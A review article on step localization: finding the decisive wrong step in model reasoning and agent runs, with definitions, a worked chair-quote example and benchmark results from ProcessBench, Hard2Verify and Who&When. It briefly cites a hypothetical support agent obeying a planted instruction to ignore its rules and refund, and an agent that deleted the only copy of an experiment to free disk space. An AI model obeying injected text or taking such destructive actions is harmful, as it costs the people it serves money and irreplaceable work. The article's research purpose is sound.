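# Locating the decisive wrong step in long reasoning chains and agent runs

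## What does it mean to locate the decisive error?

Step localization is the task of identifying the step at which a long reasoning chain or agent run went wrong. Language models write solutions many paragraphs long, and agents built on them take dozens or hundreds of actions in code repositories, web browsers and office software. When such a run fails, the person running it often learns only that the answer is wrong or that a test did not pass. To fix the system, a person or another model has to go back through the record and find the step that caused the failure.

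A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of everything the model or agent system wrote, did and observed on one task. It consists of steps. In written reasoning, a step is usually a paragraph; for an agent, it is one turn. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents a turn as a thought, an action and the observation that the environment returns. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles take turns, and the task becomes failure attribution, which means identifying both the step and the agent responsible.

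Researchers use two kinds of model to locate the decisive error. A judge is a language model prompted to assess a trajectory; researchers in mathematical reasoning call it a critic model. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer, and the earliest step it scores as wrong is its prediction of where the error lies. Locating an error differs from giving an outcome verdict, a pass-or-fail judgment of the whole trajectory. A trajectory can pass even if it contains a terrible step. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that counted as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and so destroyed the only copy of a long experiment.

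*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of step-by-step solutions in which experts marked the errors, includes a clear example of the task. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360°, the period of cosine, to get cos 208°. The error is in the third paragraph of the solution, which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°) using the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The fourth paragraph correctly uses the fact that cosine is an even function to get cos 28°, but the right answer is 152.

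The decisive error is less clear in agent runs. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) imagines a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call sends the money, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier, so a judge who picks the tool call as the error misses the source of the harm.

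### Three different targets

The *first mistake* is the earliest step that is wrong, whether or not the run later recovers. Zheng and colleagues give a model steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁ and ask for the index of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. For agents, Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if it meets three conditions: the agent commits to something rather than merely reading, the choice is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it sends the task away from any path that could still solve it. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, but they also say that a later step may offset an error, and they find that agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. The condition therefore has to mean something weaker, such as leaving the path the agent was on.

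The *decisive error* is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A reader can often see that a step is wrong by looking at it, but calling it decisive is a counterfactual claim about how the run would have ended if that step had been corrected.

The *point of no return* is the step after which every continuation fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use it as the target of their benchmark TraceElephant. Write τ≤t for the trajectory up to and including step t. Their failure step is then

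t* = min { t : every feasible continuation of τ≤t ends in failure }.

In their example, one agent invents a fact at step t, and a verifier whose job is to catch such things misses it at step t + 2. They blame the verifier because the system could still have recovered up to that point.

### The formal definition, and a test of it

The definition that most later work cites comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who introduced the Who&When dataset of failed multi-agent runs. They write Z(τ) = 1 if the system ultimately fails on trajectory τ, and Z(τ) = 0 otherwise. A pair (i, t) stands for a mistake: agent i acts at time t, and its action is wrong. An intervention on that pair keeps every earlier step as it was and replaces the wrong action with a correct one. Call the resulting trajectory τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The decisive-error indicator is

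Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

A run may contain several pairs with Δ = 1. Zhang and colleagues collect them in a set C(τ) and take the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t.

If the task was solvable to begin with, this definition makes the decisive error the same as the first mistake, because the actions after time t in the modified trajectory are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Let m be the first mistake. Every action before m is correct, so, barring bad luck in the environment, the task is still solvable when the agent reaches m. If we replace m with a correct action and make all the later actions correct too, the run succeeds, so m belongs to C(τ). No mistake comes before m, so m is the earliest member. This result is the same whether the agent later repaired the mistake or made a much worse one.

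The phrase may be only loose wording, and Zhang and colleagues may have meant that the later steps follow naturally from the corrected one. Later restatements read that way. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) write that the subsequent execution "unfolds" from the correction, without requiring it to be correct. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit. An oracle supplies the ideal action at step t, and from there the agents and the environment run again "under the same policies and scheduler". *ReCast* (2026) also has the system re-execute from the corrected action, and adds that the other steps need not be free of error.

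These changes are substantive, though the papers present them as much the same definition. The criterion is incomplete unless it specifies who continues the run after the correction. If an ideal agent does, any early mistake can count as decisive, but if the original agents do, a mistake counts only when they can still succeed after it is corrected, despite all their weaknesses.

### One run, four answers

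Suppose a system of three agents has to quote a price for forty chairs, with a delivery date taken from the customer's e-mail. An intake agent takes steps 1 to 4, a pricing agent steps 5 and 6, and a checking agent steps 7 and 8.

1. The intake agent opens the e-mail.
2. It reads "03/04" as 4 March, when the customer means 3 April.
3. It looks up the delivery address.
4. It rereads the e-mail, finds the month spelled out further down and repairs the date.
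5. The pricing agent opens last year's price table, which lists the chair at $50 instead of $60.
6. It multiplies 40 by 50 and enters $2,000. The right figure is $2,400.
7. The checking agent skips the comparison with the current catalogue.
8. It sends whatever figure the sheet contains, and the quote is wrong.

For the moment, suppose also that each agent repeats its original choice unless the correction gives it a reason to do otherwise.

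| Target | Who continues the run | Step | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Nobody; the run stays as it is | 2 | Intake |
| Decisive error, as worded by Zhang and colleagues | An ideal agent that makes no further mistakes | 2 | Intake |
| Decisive error, as worded by Xia and colleagues | The same agents | 5 | Pricing |
| Point of no return, from Chen and colleagues | Any feasible continuation | 7 | Checking |

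Step 2 is the first mistake because it is wrong and every earlier step is right, even though the intake agent corrected it two steps later. Under Zhang and colleagues' literal wording, step 2 is also the decisive error, because the quote would come out right if the date were corrected and every agent acted perfectly from then on. The intake agent is therefore blamed for a slip that had no effect on the price.

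The result is different if the same agents continue after the correction. If the date at step 2 is corrected, the pricing agent still opens last year's table. If step 5 is corrected, the multiplication at step 6 gives $2,400, so the missing check does no harm. Going back for the current table at step 6 or making the comparison at step 7 would also fix the run, but step 5 is earlier, so it is the decisive error.

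The point of no return comes later still, when the checking agent skips the comparison. The quote is already wrong after steps 5 and 6, but the check could still catch it. Once the agent skips the check, step 8 sends the figure and the run can no longer succeed. This depends on what "feasible" covers. If the agent could still stop at step 8 and consult the catalogue, the point of no return would move to step 8.

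The failure becomes visible at step 8. Liao and colleagues call this the final failure symptom and distinguish it from the decisive error.

### When the agents are random

Real agents sample their actions, so the same agent in the same position may act differently next time, and success after a correction is a probability. Suppose the intake agent always ends up with the right date, the pricing agent opens the current table in 75% of runs, and the checking agent makes its comparison in 20%, always catching an old price when it does. The system's chance of success starts at 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. It is still 0.80 after the intake agent misreads the date and after it repairs the mistake. It falls to 0.20 when the pricing agent opens the old table, and to zero when the checking agent skips the comparison.

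Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, base their definitions on the prefix value V(hₜ), the probability that the same agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with its remaining budget of steps. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. On a failed run the drops add up to the initial chance of success, so each step's share of the blame is its drop divided by that chance. In the example, step 5 lost 0.60 of the initial 0.80, or three quarters, and step 7 lost the remaining quarter. They define the point of no return separately, as the first step from which an upper confidence bound on V stays at or below a threshold, 0.15 in their study. In the example that is step 7.

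The earliest-pair rule can pick the wrong step here because the agents are random. They succeed four times in five when the date is corrected at step 2 and the run continues, but they succeed just as often when the misread date is left in place and the run is repeated from there. Either way, the pricing agent gets another chance to pick the right table. Someone who tried the correction once would probably conclude that step 2 was decisive. Shah points out that rerunning from an early step resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step looks like a cause. Shah's remedy is to take the latest step at which deciding again still rescues the run. That would be step 7, given enough reruns to tell a 20% success rate from zero.

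So even with the same agents continuing, the largest drop picks out step 5 and the latest rescue picks out step 7. Both calculations are correct, but the largest drop shows where the system's chance of success fell most, while the latest rescue shows the last point where someone could still have stepped in. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which replaces one action and lets the same agent continue, acknowledges that a successful repair may or may not coincide with the earliest cause of a failure.

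Some failed runs have no decisive error. If the intake agent had not repaired the date, the quote would have had two independent faults, and correcting either one alone would have left the other. If the agents repeated their choices, C(τ) would then be empty under the same-agents rule. Rahman and colleagues report that about 43% of the runs that failed their task went wrong gradually, with no single turning point.

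Points of no return can be even rarer. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched simulated customer-service runs for an action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures. Most of the agents had stopped while the goal was still reachable.

### What annotators and judges actually look for

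The people and models that produce labels rarely use the formula. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then one step by that agent. In one prompt, they ask judges for the step where the responsible agent first made a mistake, and in another they ask for the most critical mistake. In the chair example, a careful reader allowed to name any agent could answer "step 2" to the first prompt and "step 5" to the second.

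Other prompts blend the targets further. A prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error critical if the run could have succeeded without it. That is the decisive error, but the prompt then tells the model to prefer the step where a repeated mistake originated. *SearchAuditor* (2026), on search agents, targets the step at which the failure path "becomes established", which could mean either the decisive error or the point of no return. The instructions in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) break ties by choosing the first point that blocks recovery over the earliest deviation.

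A few researchers distinguish the origin of a failure from its decisive step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own origin labels with the decisive steps in Who&When, but does not expect them to match exactly because the two "answer different questions". It counts a disagreement only when the origin comes after the decisive step.

### Why mathematics benchmarks mark only the first error

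In written mathematics, the first mistake is the natural target because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Each later step follows from the one before but builds on the mistake, so annotators could disagree about whether to call it correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore have them stop at the earliest error, where the judgment is still clear.

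Whether an error is decisive also depends on what is being assessed. A proof with a false line is faulty even if its final answer is right. An agent's run is usually graded on the state it leaves behind, such as a repaired program or a correct order, and a mistake the agent later fixed may leave no trace there. Rahman and colleagues nonetheless use the first mistake as the target for agents too, arguing that a long run typically goes wrong at a single step. Their own 30.5% recovery rate is reason for caution, because the first mistake in a run is well defined but may not have decided the outcome.

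Training data for PRMs can blur this too. Zheng and colleagues describe one PRM, Math-Shepherd, whose step labels are based on estimates of how often a step leads to the correct final answer. These estimates are close to Shen and colleagues' prefix value. A wrong step could score well if it is harmless, and a valid step could score badly if it leads to a dead end.

### How the answers are scored

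*Exact step accuracy* is the share of failed trajectories in which the named step is the labeled one. For a set D of failed trajectories, with t̂ the named step and t* the label,

exact step accuracy = (number of trajectories in D with t̂ = t*) / |D|.

*Agent accuracy* is the same fraction, counted for agents instead of steps. Only one agent acts at each step, so a judge who names the right step has also identified the right agent, but a judge can name the right agent and still get the step wrong. In the chair example, a random guess has a one in three chance of naming the right agent and a one in eight chance of naming the right step.

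*Tolerance* relaxes the step score. With a tolerance of k, an answer counts as correct if |t̂ − t*| ≤ k. This makes sense for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but its usefulness depends on the length of the run. If the label is step 5 of 8, a tolerance of 3 accepts every step except the first. A positional baseline, which names a fixed position without reading the run, would be counted as correct here for always naming the last step. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left logs of at most ten steps out of their tolerance analysis. Rahman and colleagues also report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the named step and the labeled one.

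All these scores assume that the run failed. In first-error detection the model may also answer that there is no error, and a measure has to penalize both missed errors and false alarms. Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies: A₁, the share of faulty solutions in which the model names the exact first wrong step, and A₂, the share of sound solutions that it passes as correct. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean,

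F1 = 2 A₁ A₂ / (A₁ + A₂).

A model that marks every solution correct has A₂ = 1 and A₁ = 0, so it scores zero. A model that finds 40% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores about 55%, below the plain average of 65%.

The name can cause confusion because Rahman and colleagues also report an F1 score. Theirs is the ordinary one, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that really failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged). It measures only the judge's verdict on whether a run failed, so a judge could have a high F1 without ever naming the right step.

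## How accurately do models find the first wrong step in written reasoning?

This line of research began with two datasets from 2023. Lightman and colleagues released one of them, PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people marked each step as good, neutral or bad. They found that feedback on every step trains a better reward model than feedback on the final answer alone. Labelling took a lot of work. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 800,000 labels to cover only 12,000 problems. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) points out that annotators had to match reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the final labels could be wrong. PRM800K was also less useful for testing than for training, since Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 solutions in it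 that ran to the end and could serve as test cases.

BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen and colleagues released the same year, tested how well prompted models could find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. The tasks were simple and had clear answers, such as sorting words alphabetically, but GPT-4, the best model they tried, was right only about half the time.

### ProcessBench

Most later work reports results on ProcessBench, the benchmark that contains the cos 568° problem. Zheng and colleagues built it from 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to Olympiad level. The benchmark has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 for each of the other three datasets. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because models divide their text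 differently, Zheng and colleagues used another model to redraw the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph is roughly one complete step in the argument. Solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on the dataset.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all for this reason. Even among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions with errors, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% for error-free GSM8K solutions. Many of the hardest cases are therefore missing from the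 benchmark, and models would probably score lower on an unfiltered sample.

The labels also show how often models reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In each dataset, half the solutions had a correct final answer. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of these on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The increase may be partly because annotators also counted missing justifications as errors, and harder problems require more justification. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

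### How a score becomes a named step

A PRM usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher turns the scores into an answer with a threshold. If pₜ is the score of step t and θ is the threshold, the predicted first error is

t̂ = min { t : pₜ < θ },

or −1 if no score falls below θ.

Suppose a PRM scores five steps at 0.97, 0.88, 0.61, 0.34 and 0.90, and the predicted error is the first step that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, that is step 4. With 0.7 it is step 3, and with 0.3 the solution passes. The high score at step 5 makes no difference. Raising the threshold can only move the predicted error earlier or flag a solution that would have passed, so the PRM misses fewer errors but flags more sound solutions.

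The choice of threshold affects the results. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5. Zheng and colleagues instead tuned the threshold on GSM8K for two Skywork PRMs and kept the same value for the harder problems. When they tuned it separately for OlympiadBench, the larger PRM's F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mainly because it accepted more of the sound solutions. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses a different rule, based on how much the score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next.

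A critic needs no threshold. Zheng and colleagues give it the problem and the numbered paragraphs of the solution, and ask for the index of the first wrong paragraph. The critic can reason at length before it answers. On the cos 568° problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tested the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) with θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly named the third paragraph.

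A critic also receives the whole solution, while a conventional PRM receives only the steps up to the one it is scoring. This matters when a solution includes steps that make sense only in light of later ones. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a PRM that also reads the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. In the paper's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the PRM placed the error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

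Their PRM writes out an analysis before each verdict, as a critic does, so PRMs and critics are no longer clearly distinct. Written explanations do not always help, though. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues trained one PRM to give only verdicts and another to explain each verdict first. The verdict-only PRM scored slightly higher on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7.

### Scores in 2024

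When Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench, the best critics were well ahead of the PRMs. These are their F1 scores:

| Model | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
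| Llama-3.3-70B | Critic | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Scores fell as the problems got harder, though some models lost more than others. Skywork-PRM-7B scored higher than Zheng and colleagues' own PRM on GSM8K but less than half as high as theirs on Omni-MATH. They trained theirs on the human labels in PRM800K, and they suspect that PRMs trained on automatically produced labels, such as Math-Shepherd, generalize poorly to harder problems and to solutions by other models. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, lost only about 11 points between the easiest and the hardest set. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model also used as a critic, averaged only 5.1.

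Each open critic model answered eight times and its majority answer counted, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once. QwQ-32B-Preview's average F1 was 71.5 with majority voting, but about 49 with a single answer chosen greedily (always taking the most likely next word).

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not clearly beaten o1-mini's result. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models as critics on ProcessBench. With extended reasoning on, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. Without it, GPT-5.5 dropped to 72.7, while Gemini-3.8-flash lost only a point.

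The highest score they report for a PRM is 78.3, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had already described that score as the state of the art for the benchmark. The largest version of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' PRM, from November 2026, scores 75.8 with about a fifth as many parameters. They say it outperforms strong baselines, but their comparison leaves out the higher-scoring Qwen model.

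GPT-5.5 is probably not worse at this than o1-mini, despite its lower score. Differences between test set-ups explain some of the gap. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 for Zheng and colleagues, with eight votes, and 52.6 for Sun and colleagues, who averaged three runs. But o1-mini and GPT-5.5 each answered only once, so voting cannot explain the difference between them. The prompts and the models' strictness may also matter. A model loses points for objecting to steps the annotators accepted, even when its objection is defensible.

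The easiest part of ProcessBench was already close to the maximum score in 2024, when o1-mini scored 93.2 on GSM8K. On the Olympiad-level problems, o1-mini's scores were 13 to 18 points below 100, but nobody has measured how much of that gap a perfect judge could close. The expert annotators often disagreed at first, and Zheng and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong, especially on the hardest problems. An average in the high eighties may therefore be near the practical limit. The benchmark can still separate weak judges from strong ones, but it is a poor way to rank the best. The models in these comparisons date from spring 2026 or earlier.

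### Missed errors and false alarms

Two models with similar F1 scores can fail in opposite ways. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a model under-critical when it accepts a faulty solution as sound and over-critical when it finds an error in a sound one. The two accuracies behind the F1 score show the difference. These are results on Omni-MATH, from Zheng and colleagues, Pisano and Navigli and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues:

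| Model | Type | First error named correctly, faulty solutions (%) | Sound solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Critic | 0.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Critic | 32.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 29.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 55.2 | 83.0 |
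| GPRM-14B | PRM | 72.5 | 78.3 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepts almost every solution and Llama-3.1-8B almost never accepts a sound one, so neither is useful. GPT-4o fails to accept about a third of the sound solutions, so a developer who relied on it would often look for mistakes that don't exist. GPRM-14B does much better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on faulty solutions but is somewhat more likely to report errors in sound ones.

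Nearly every model in the table does better on sound solutions than on faulty ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of detecting errors in flawed reasoning. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, however, because a model only has to report no error on a sound solution but has to pick the exact step on a faulty one. A low score on faulty solutions could mean that the model found no error or that it picked the wrong step.

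Sun and colleagues tested models on LSR-Ben, their benchmark of solutions to science and logic problems. For each faulty solution, they recorded whether the model named a step before the first real error or overlooked that error. The four best PRMs failed mostly by overlooking the error, which they did in 52.7% of cases on average. They named a step too early in 22.7% and were exactly right in about a quarter. The four best critics, running without extended reasoning, overlooked the error in 26.6% of cases, named a step too early in 28.6%, and were right in about 45%.

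Critics' mistakes are more evenly split between naming a step too early and missing the error, but GPT-5.5 named a step too early in 41.7% of the faulty solutions and missed the error in only 18.1%. This fits the suspicion that strictness lowers its ProcessBench score, though Sun and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for mathematics.

### Science and logic

Most PRMs are trained only on mathematics, and their accuracy does not transfer well to other subjects. LSR-Ben contains 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators labeled each solution. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, averages 37.4 on LSR-Ben. Gemini-3.8-flash drops much less, from 84.4 to 64.4.

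LSR-Ben differs from ProcessBench in solution length as well as subject matter. Its solutions average 13.7 steps, about twice as many, so the model has more places to go wrong. Training still seems to matter. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter PRM whose training data goes beyond mathematics, averages 34.1 on LSR-Ben, close to the much larger Qwen model, despite scoring only 51.5 on ProcessBench. Pisano and Navigli found a similar drop on another benchmark, MR-Ben, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics and averaged 28.2 across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

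### Finer tests and longer reasoning

ProcessBench has one label per solution, while PRMBench, from 2025, has a label for every step. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRMBench has 83,456 step labels across 6,216 problems. A language model inserted particular kinds of errors into correct solutions, such as circular logic or a contradiction with an earlier step, so the benchmark can be used to test which kinds a PRM catches. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 78.5 on steps that confidently state something false but only 49.0 on redundant steps, which may be true but add nothing.

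The overall PRMBench score is inflated because it averages an F1 score for correct reasoning with one for erroneous reasoning, and the first is much easier to get right. Pisano and Navigli report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 91.5 on correct reasoning and 39.4 on errors, for an overall score of 65.5. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues have since reached 74.6 overall. It is uncertain how well these results carry over to ordinary use because, as Pandit and colleagues argue, errors that a model inserts on purpose may not resemble natural ones.

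DeltaBench (He et al., 2025) tests how well models find errors in the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering. These chains contain false starts and corrections, so the model may later withdraw a wrong statement. The best critic in the original tests, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of about 41 at finding the faulty sections. That result predates most current reasoning models.

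### Proofs at the frontier

Strong models make errors that are harder to see. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from recent Olympiads and other competitions. Most of the problems call for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a judge cannot just compare the result with a known one. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps, and they marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

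GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, on the same kind of F1 as in ProcessBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0. A score of 37 is poor but not worse than chance. Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50, which is too high because it assumes a judge who is right on half the faulty solutions. Someone guessing among about nine steps would pick the right one far less often.

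The weaker critics failed mainly because they accepted almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but had proved it only at a single point. The human graders caught the gap, but the critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning it. Each sentence in an argument like this can look reasonable, so to notice the error, the judge has to check whether the proof supports the full claim.

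Pandit and colleagues also found that critics' scores depend on how the question is asked. They asked critics either for the number of the first wrong step or for a verdict on every step, taking the first "no" as the answer. Asking for a verdict on every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that going through every step forces a closer reading, which helps only if the model can judge the steps.

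Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high also increased its F1 for labeling individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over several quick answers from a smaller model in the same family gave almost no improvement, whereas voting gave QwQ-32B-Preview a large gain on ProcessBench. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it helps little if the model misses the same gap every time.

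### When the first error is a trivial one

Labeling only the first mistake is less useful for long proofs. A proof may contain a notation slip on its first page and a fatal gap on its third, and a judge who names the gap has found the more important problem. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate recoverable errors from fatal ones, which invalidate the argument. Their VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems, with the first fatal error marked in each invalid proof. The marked error is closer to a decisive error than to a first mistake, although they did not rerun the proofs with that step corrected.

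Kong and colleagues score each model first on whether it correctly called the proof valid or invalid, and then on a stricter standard, in which another language model checks whether its explanation and the location of the error also match the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting dropped from 76.0 to 64.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model on the stricter score, dropped from 74.1 to 65.1. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but met the stricter standard on only 55.1%, so in about a quarter of its correct rejections, the explanation or the location did not match. Because the stricter score combines explanation and location, it does not show how often the location alone was wrong.

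GPT-5.5 was again too strict, rejecting 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases, Kong and colleagues found that it had treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation, as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of invalid ones.

Models that write better proofs are generally better at rejecting bad ones. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between the two abilities was 0.78 on problems that appeared in both the proving and the checking test. The correlation between proving ability and the overall checking score was only 0.21, partly because some of the strongest provers, including GPT-5.5, also rejected many valid proofs.

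## How accurately do judges name the responsible agent and step in a multi-agent failure?

The usual test of failure attribution is Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with their definition of the decisive error. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, annotators recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for their choice. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that require web searches, file reading or calculation.

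The dataset's short part, called algorithm-generated, contains 126 runs of CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for every task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the long part, called hand-crafted, contains 58 runs of Magentic-One. The dataset covers 127 systems if each CaptainAgent team counts as one. Magentic-One is called hand-crafted because people designed its fixed team, in which an orchestrator plans the work and passes it to specialists such as a web-browsing agent, but the failures in both parts occurred naturally.

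Chen and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 model calls per run in the short part and 28.8 in the long part. The long logs contain many more numbered steps than model calls, because Magentic-One logs the orchestrator's choice of the next speaker as several entries. A judge therefore has to pick the right entry out of dozens, and some neighboring entries belong to the same decision.

### Three ways to prompt a judge

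Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures, and most later papers reuse at least one of them. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge receives the task and the whole log in a single prompt, then names the responsible agent and step.

In the *step-by-step* procedure, the judge receives the log one step at a time and decides whether each step contains the decisive error. The first step it flags is the answer, and the procedure ends there, so the judge never sees what happened afterwards.

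In *binary search*, the judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the error. It then receives only that half and repeats this until one step is left.

These procedures differ greatly in how much text the judge has to read. Suppose a log has n steps of equal length. All at once, the judge reads n steps. With binary search, it reads n + n/2 + n/4 and so on, or about 2n. Step by step, it reads 1 + 2 + … + t = t(t + 1)/2 if it stops at step t, because every prompt repeats the earlier steps. For a log of 29 steps where the step-by-step judge stops at step 20, the totals are 29, about 58 and 210 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured token use in the same order, at roughly 17,000, 35,000 and 88,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

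The procedures also tend to pick different mistakes. Step-by-step judging often picks the first mistake, even when the prompt asks for the decisive one. In the chair example, a step-by-step judge that flags the misread date at step 2 stops before reaching step 4, where the intake agent corrects the date, and step 5, where the pricing agent opens the wrong table.

### GPT-4o in 2025

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their main judge. These are their 2025 results when the judge also received the correct answer to the task:

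| Procedure | Agent, short part (%) | Step, short part (%) | Agent, long part (%) | Step, long part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

GPT-4o named the responsible agent more often when it read the whole log at once, and the exact step more often when it read the log one step at a time. With the whole log, it found the agent in more than half the logs in each part, but usually picked the wrong one of that agent's steps. Going step by step, it found the agent less often, but on the short part, when it found the agent, it usually found the exact step too. On the long part, going step by step found the exact step in only one more log. A likely reason for the difference between the methods is that the full log shows whose work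 ended up in the wrong answer, while going step by step makes the judge examine each step.

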